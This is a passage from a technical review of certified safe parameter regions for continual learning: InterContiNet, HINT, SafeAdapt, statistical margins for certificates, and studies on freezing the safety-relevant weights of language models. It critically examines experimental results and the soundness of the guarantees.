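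Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also describe a softer method, which these experiments did not test. It subtracts a penalty $\sum_i \beta_i d_i$ from the objective, where $\beta_i$ is the importance of weight $i$. If importance for the old task is proportional to sensitivity, so that $\beta_i = c\, s_i$, the penalty equals $c$ times the slack used. Every box that uses all the slack then gets the same penalty, so the penalty can't change which of them is best. A soft penalty is therefore most likely to help when it includes information that the bound does not, such as which weights the next task needs.

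For classifiers on top of language models, lookahead did at least as well as the search without freezing in every setting tested. Without lookahead data, freezing made little difference.

### What lookahead assumes

To use a lookahead buffer, a developer needs a sample of the next task's data before the region is final, and the sample has to resemble later data. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues mention planned support for more languages or patient groups, where a developer might have such a sample. The comparison between 0.73 and 0.20 therefore measures the value of having this information, not the value of a better search method.

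A misleading sample of lookahead data doesn't endanger safety, which depends only on the final certificate. Even if an attacker chose the data, the worst result would be a safe region containing no parameters that perform well on the real task.

A developer who already has all the data for the next task hardly needs a region, because they can train on that data, check the resulting model against the specification, and repeat if it fails. Lookahead makes more sense when the sample is small and the full data will arrive later, or when a customer will train the model on private data.

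### Should the next task be part of the problem?

Volume only stands in for what a developer wants, which is a good model for the next task. We could put that aim into the objective:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \max_{D' \in \mathcal{D}}\; \min_{\theta' \in T(\alpha)} \mathcal{L}(\theta', D') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\theta' \in T(\alpha)} \hat\phi(\theta') \le \delta .$$

The developer chooses a region, the least favourable task from a set $\mathcal{D}$ arrives, and training finds the best model for that task inside the region. Operations researchers call this a two-stage problem, because one decision comes before the uncertainty is resolved and a correction comes after. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* shows that the two-stage versions of 25 classic NP-complete problems, including the travelling salesman problem, are complete for $\Sigma_3^P$, one level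 above $\Sigma_2^P$, the class for choosing a region. The theorem does not cover neural networks, but it suggests that the third level would make an already hard problem harder.

This objective reflects the purpose more directly than volume does, but the region it favors depends on $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains every possible dataset, it includes the old task with all its labels wrong. No safe model does well on that dataset, so the worst case is bad for every region and barely helps us choose between them. The safety condition can cover all future data because it doesn't require the model to learn from them, but a measure of usefulness requires an assumption about which tasks are likely.

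An average over a list of $K$ plausible tasks avoids both problems:

$$\min_{\alpha,\, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_K}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}(\theta_k, D_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_1, \dots, \theta_K \in T(\alpha), \quad \max_{\theta' \in T(\alpha)} \hat\phi(\theta') \le \delta .$$

Here we choose the region together with one model for each task. The question is still whether some choice makes every point in the region safe, so with fixed-precision parameters the problem stays in $\Sigma_2^P$. Replacing the inner maximum with the IBP bound again gives a single-level problem that gradient steps can handle, though it requires storing and training $K$ extra models. If the list of tasks is short, the solution might fit those tasks closely and leave little room for others, so it would be sensible to keep a log-volume term in the objective. Freezing weights with a lookahead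 buffer is an approximation that takes less compute. It uses the sample to decide which weights may move, but not how far each may move.

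## What have experiments found, and what do their certificates promise?

An experiment with a certified region gives two accuracies for each old task. The observed accuracy is measured on the updated model. The certified floor is a sound lower bound on the accuracy after any permitted update. Only the floor is a guarantee, and a method can have excellent observed accuracy with a floor too low to be useful.

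Most of the experiments split a dataset into a sequence of tasks and train on one task at a time. These benchmarks come in three versions. In the task-incremental version, the model is told which task each example belongs to and only has to choose between that task's classes. In the domain-incremental version, the model isn't told the task, but every task uses the same labels, such as odd and even for digits. In the class-incremental version, the model isn't told the task and has to choose among all the classes it has been trained on so far.

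### InterContiNet and HINT

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* compares InterContiNet with several methods that have no guarantee. One is Learning without Forgetting (LwF), which trains the new model to reproduce the old model's outputs on the new data. The table gives the average accuracy (in percent) over all five tasks at the end of training. The last column is for a network trained on all the data at once.

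| Benchmark | Plain training | EWC | LwF | InterContiNet | All data at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, task-incremental | 96.3 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 98.9 | 99.7 |
| MNIST, domain-incremental | 64.6 | 76.9 | 82.8 | 77.8 | 99.0 |
| MNIST, class-incremental | 19.0 | 18.9 | 49.4 | 40.7 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10, task-incremental | 64.7 | 67.3 | 93.0 | 72.6 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10, domain-incremental | 69.2 | 70.3 | 77.0 | 69.5 | 90.5 |
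| CIFAR-10, class-incremental | 15.6 | 11.8 | 13.9 | 19.1 | 82.7 |

InterContiNet's observed accuracy is respectable, but its certificates guarantee very little of it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The guarantee had to cover 80% or 90% of the network's accuracy on MNIST, but only 10% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on a 20-task version of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 could therefore be as low as 10%, although guessing between two classes gives 50%.

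Networks often did much better than their floors. On pictures of clothing, InterContiNet with a fraction of 5% kept its accuracy on the first task above 90% throughout. The floors apply only to the training examples, and the method estimates them from running averages over the last few batches. Guarantees about new examples would require a final check on separate data.

The step size for adjusting the interval widths differed so much between benchmarks that a user may have to search a huge range to find one that works. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also report that InterContiNet's intervals tend to collapse, which leaves the network no room to learn later tasks. In the original experiments, the network could still learn after 20 tasks, but those experiments used the 5% floor, which requires little shrinking.

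*HINT* (Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues, 2024) moves the intervals into a smaller space. Each task has an embedding, a short list of numbers, and each number has its own interval. Together these intervals form a box, which a second network, the hypernetwork, turns into a box of weights for the classifier. If the embedding boxes of all tasks overlap, any point in the overlap gives one set of weights for all of them.

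HINT's accuracy was higher than InterContiNet's on every benchmark that both papers report. It reached 90.9% on task-incremental CIFAR-10, compared with 72.6% for InterContiNet, and 79.2% on 20-task CIFAR-100, compared with 42.0%. Part of the gain may come from batch normalisation, which HINT's classifier includes and InterContiNet left out to keep its bounds valid. The class-incremental results are hard to interpret because one table gives 24.2% for CIFAR-10 and another gives 72.9%. On CIFAR-100, a single set of weights for all tasks reached only about 15%.

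HINT's guarantee is weaker than InterContiNet's. Training on a new task changes the hypernetwork, so an old embedding no longer produces the same weights. A penalty discourages such changes but can't prevent them, and Krukowski and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only while the penalty is effective. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues left HINT out of their comparisons because it has no hard constraint on the hypernetwork and so isn't strictly sound.

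### Image classifiers with maximised regions

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared their method with plain training, EWC, LwF and InterContiNet on Split-MNIST, over 100 random allocations of digits to tasks. The network had two convolutional layers and one dense layer, with fewer than 100,000 parameters, and the certified regions covered all of them. After each task they computed a new region and intersected it with the earlier ones, so later updates had to stay inside the certified region of every task so far.

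Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues plot the accuracies and floors and describe them mostly in words. In the task-incremental version, all the continual-learning methods preserved the old tasks. In the other two versions, average accuracy fell as the tasks accumulated. The certified method was competitive with the baselines in both, and it retained the first task better in the domain-incremental version. Among the baselines, only InterContiNet had floors, and these were close to its observed accuracy. They interpret this as a sign of collapsed intervals. A small gap between floor and accuracy is therefore not always good, because a region that contains only the trained model has no gap.

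For Split-CIFAR10, they started from ResNet18, a pre-trained image network, and trained all of it on the first task. After that, they trained only the final classifier, and the region covered only its parameters. The main text describes this classifier as a linear layer, but the appendix describes it as a multilayer network. The difference affects how we read the floors, because IBP is exact for each example on a linear layer but not on a network with hidden layers. The main text also describes a random allocation of classes to tasks, while the appendix lists hand-picked pairs such as cat and truck.

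In the domain-incremental version, the certified method had consistently higher observed accuracy than the baselines, but its floors were below the accuracy the baselines achieved. That is normal for a worst-case guarantee, but it means a developer who only wants good average results has little reason to choose the method for its floors. The class-incremental version was very hard for every method, although the certified one preserved the first task much better than the others.

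Storing old data helped considerably. If the model hasn't reached a target accuracy on the new task, this variant draws 200 stored examples from each old task, computes a new region around the current parameters and continues training. With a buffer of 15,000 examples, it outperformed A-GEM, which uses stored examples to restrict gradient steps, in the class-incremental version of Split-MNIST. But 15,000 examples are a quarter of MNIST's training set, and storing them gives up one advantage of a certified region, that the old data need not remain available. The new region can also extend beyond the original one, so the original certificate may no longer cover the model.

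The timings come from training on two Split-MNIST tasks, averaged over 50 runs:

| Method | Total time | Time spent on the region |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 16.1 s | none |
| EWC | 15.2 s | none |
| Maximised region | 43.2 s | 12.9 s |
| InterContiNet | 70.1 s | 51.8 s |

Computing the region took a quarter as long as computing InterContiNet's. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute most of the overhead to this step, but by their figures it accounts for only 13 of the 27 extra seconds. Much of the rest probably comes from projecting onto several saved regions during training. For a network this small, retesting on the old data would be faster if that data were still available.

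### Text classifiers on frozen embeddings

In their language experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a linear layer on top of frozen embeddings to detect hate speech in Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments. They then certified a region for the layer's parameters and updated the layer on each of five other hate-speech datasets, using embeddings from five language models. The specification set a minimum for balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless comments. In a second experiment, they trained a sentiment classifier on English tweets from XLM-T, a collection of tweets in eight languages, and updated it on tweets in other languages.

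The certified layers kept most of their accuracy on the original task, and their floors were high enough to be informative. On the new datasets, the restriction sometimes lowered accuracy slightly. Some results matched or exceeded the baseline, but the comparison is weak. The hate-speech plots compare all five embedding models with one baseline, EWC with the M2-BERT embeddings. The sentiment plots also use one baseline, with the Voyage-3 embeddings. A certified layer could therefore beat the baseline just because it uses better embeddings.

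These are also favourable conditions for certification. IBP is exact for each example here, and the layer has only thousands of adjustable weights, while the language model beneath it may have billions. Because the language model itself never changes, the results support certified updates to a classifier that uses its features, but they don't cover fine-tuning that makes a chatbot start answering harmful requests.

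### SafeAdapt in grid worlds

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses ice to reach a goal, and the holes in the ice are in different places in the second task. In Poisoned Apple, the agent collects safe apples and avoids poisoned ones, whose positions change between tasks. The certificate covered the whole policy network, which had about 5,600 parameters in Frozen Lake and 73,000 in Poisoned Apple. Each experiment compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted fine-tuning and EWC over ten random seeds.

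The results for a 4×4 Frozen Lake are below. The critical states are the ones on SafeAdapt's list.

| Policy | Critical states with a safe action chosen | Safe episodes, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unrestricted fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

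A small loss of safety across critical states can make most episodes unsafe. After unrestricted fine-tuning, the agent still chose a safe action in 88% of these states, but only 10% of its episodes were safe because its paths included the remaining states. In Poisoned Apple, both baselines chose safe actions in 93% of critical states, yet all their episodes were safe because the agents never visited the other 7%. SafeAdapt's certificate also excluded unsafe actions in those states, which would matter if the agent started somewhere else.

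A safe policy may still perform badly. In Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt's reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, as it did with unrestricted fine-tuning. The specification covered only dangerous actions, so it did not require the agent to keep collecting the old apples.

On larger lakes, SafeAdapt remained safe in every critical state, while the baselines chose safe actions in 49% to 79% of them. On an 8×8 grid, SafeAdapt's success rate on the new task fell to 0.88, compared with 1.00 for both baselines. The drop probably comes from a single failed run. If each run either succeeds or fails, ten runs can't average 0.88, but seven successes in eight runs match both that mean and the reported standard deviation of 0.33. The evidence that larger grids leave too little room to learn is therefore weak. The EWC baseline also used the same penalty strength in both environments, and a stronger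 penalty might have preserved more safety.

### How sampling affects the guarantee

SafeAdapt can check every critical state because there are finitely many. A classifier has to work on unseen examples, so its certificate needs the Hoeffding margin, which is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 examples at 95% confidence.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues state this margin for the average score of one updated model. The argument is valid for a single model chosen without using the sample. But the safety definition covers every possible new dataset, including one built by an attacker who has a copy of the sample. The attacker could look for a model that gets all 1,000 examples right and nearly everything else wrong. Its error rate on the sample would be zero, and adding 3.9 percentage points would not give a valid bound on its true error rate.

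We can avoid this problem by applying the margin to the bound for the whole region. For a fixed region $T$ and a fresh sample, the IBP bounds $\phi_{\text{IBP}}$ on single examples satisfy

$$\max_{\theta' \in T} \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta', x, y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\phi_{\text{IBP}}(T, x, y)\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_{\text{IBP}}(T, x_i, y_i) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}} .$$

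The first inequality always holds, and the second holds with probability at least $1 - \beta$. The right-hand side doesn't depend on which model the update produces, so one sample covers all the models in $T$ at once. If the region contained the attacker's model for every possible sample, then for almost any fresh example, some model in the region would get it wrong. IBP couldn't certify most of the fresh examples, and the region would fail.

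Suppose the limit is a 10% error rate. A region passes if IBP leaves at most 61 of 1,000 fresh examples uncertified, because $0.061$ plus the Hoeffding margin of $0.039$ is just within the limit. Since each example either passes or fails, we can instead use the exact binomial distribution, which allows about 84 uncertified examples. Methods that check all the examples together also keep the guarantee, because McDiarmid's inequality, a generalisation of Hoeffding's, gives the same margin for the worst average score in the region.

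### Why the sample must be fresh

The examples that guided the search for a region can't certify it, because the search fits the region to those examples. Suppose 300 pixels each contain ink in one picture out of 1,000, independently of each other. By chance, about 110 of these pixels will be blank in all 1,000 pictures that the search uses. Changing the weights on those 110 pixels has no effect on the search's pictures, so the search can make the weights' intervals enormous. But about 10% of new pictures have ink in at least one of the 110 pixels, and IBP may be unable to certify any of those pictures. The region could have a bound of 6% on the search's pictures and 16% on new ones, a difference far larger than the margin.

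Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for an evaluation set that plays no part in training, but their printed algorithm uses the same data for training and the region search. If the experiments followed it without a separate final sample, their floors are valid for those examples, but the stated confidence doesn't apply to new ones. A developer can avoid this by setting aside a third sample and using it only for the final certificate.

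The margin grows when the sample is small or has to support several guarantees:

- With the 200 stored examples per task in the buffer experiments, the margin is 8.7 percentage points. Reusing the buffer also weakens the guarantee, because earlier draws have already influenced the model.
- For five tasks with 1,000 examples each, keeping the total risk at 5% means allowing each task a risk of 1%. The margin then rises to 4.8 points.
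- Balanced accuracy gives each example of a rare class more weight. With 100 hateful and 900 harmless comments, the margin is about 6.5 points.

Bounding the rate of a rare harm takes a much larger sample. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on at most 0.1% of cases, we need about 3,000 fresh examples, and IBP has to certify all of them. Scores without an upper limit, such as cross-entropy, are also a problem for these inequalities. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest capping such scores, but the certificate then covers only the capped score, and very large losses may go undetected.

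### What the certificate covers

The 95% confidence applies to the sample, not to each update. Unless the sample was misleading, all updates that stay in the region are safe, however many there are. If it was misleading, they may all rely on the same false certificate.

The guarantee also applies only to the distribution that the sample came from. If a hate-speech detector is certified on Jigsaw comments, the guarantee doesn't cover other websites, or Jigsaw comments written after the slang has changed. An average can also hide failures concentrated in one group. A medical model could meet a 10% limit on errors while getting every case wrong for a group that makes up 5% of patients. To protect that group, the developer would need a separate specification for it and enough examples from the group to certify that specification.

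SafeAdapt's guarantee needs no confidence level, but it depends on a complete and correct list of dangerous actions. If the list leaves out a hole, the proof doesn't cover it. The theorem in Anisimov and colleagues' paper also assumes that the agent always takes its most likely action. During training, the agent usually picks actions at random according to their probabilities, so it could take a dangerous one even with certified parameters. The certificate applies only to the old task, so the agent can still fall into the new task's holes while it learns where they are.

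### Evidence on whole language models

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that their method can accommodate arbitrarily large foundation models. This is true for a small layer on top of a frozen model, as in their experiments. The nearly frozen early layers remain an obstacle to updating the model's own weights.

Another approach is to find the weights that a language model's safety depends on and freeze them during fine-tuning. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four methods for finding these weights still select the same ones when the harmful questions used to find them change. Researchers call the selected weights a "safety region", but it is a list of important weights, not a set of values proved safe. Freezing them doesn't limit how far the other weights can move.

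They applied each method with ten sets of harmful questions, mostly to models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. To measure agreement, they divided the number of weights a method selected with all ten sets by the number it selected with at least one. For most models and methods the result was between 0.28 and 0.72, but one method scored only 0.01 on a version of Mistral 7B. They couldn't reproduce the results of another method, which selects whole layers. When they removed the weights that also mattered for harmless questions, agreement fell to between 0.15 and 0.37 for methods that select individual weights.

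Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't reliably find a stable safety region. But their measure is strict and can be low even when the lists agree substantially. If ten lists of equal size have 80% of their weights in common and the rest of each list is unique, the measure is $0.8/(0.8 + 10 \times 0.2) \approx 0.29$. Ten random lists that each contain 1% of the weights would score almost exactly zero. The results still give good reason to doubt that one list protects against every kind of harmful request. They don't provide a proof or an estimate of how safe a model remains when the selected weights are frozen.

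*Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) studies regions as sets of parameter values, which is the sense used for certificates. It looks for directions in which the parameters can move while the network's outputs on a given dataset stay the same. Some of these directions provably keep the outputs exactly the same. If a change to a layer's weights gives zero when multiplied by every input the layer receives from the dataset, the layer's outputs stay the same, however large the change.

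These exactly safe directions made up at most 7% of the parameters in the later hidden layers of their MNIST networks. A larger group, between 16% and 64%, leaves the outputs unchanged as long as each unit keeps responding to its input at the same rate, which for ReLU units means that none switches on or off. Beyond that range the outputs can change, so the researchers sampled random directions to find a distance at which, with 95% confidence, at most 10% of directions changed the outputs by more than a small tolerance. This distance was at least 100 times as large as for ordinary directions.

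Lanzillotta and Hofmann call these distances certified, but the distances are statistical estimates for random directions, checked at a finite number of steps. Fine-tuning doesn't move the parameters in a random direction, and an attacker could look for the 10% of directions that fail. The paper also derives a conservative bound that holds in all the chosen directions, which is closer to the guarantee required for a safe update.

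Even the exact proof covers only the given dataset. In a language model, a layer with 4,096 inputs that has processed 1,000 words has at least 3,096 input directions that none of those words used. Its weights could change without limit along these directions without changing its outputs for those words, but the next word might use one of the directions, and its output could then change. In the MNIST networks, between 93.8% and 99.0% of the harmless directions in the hidden layers remained harmless after new pictures doubled the size of the dataset. The tests on larger networks covered the final layers of two image classifiers, ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50.
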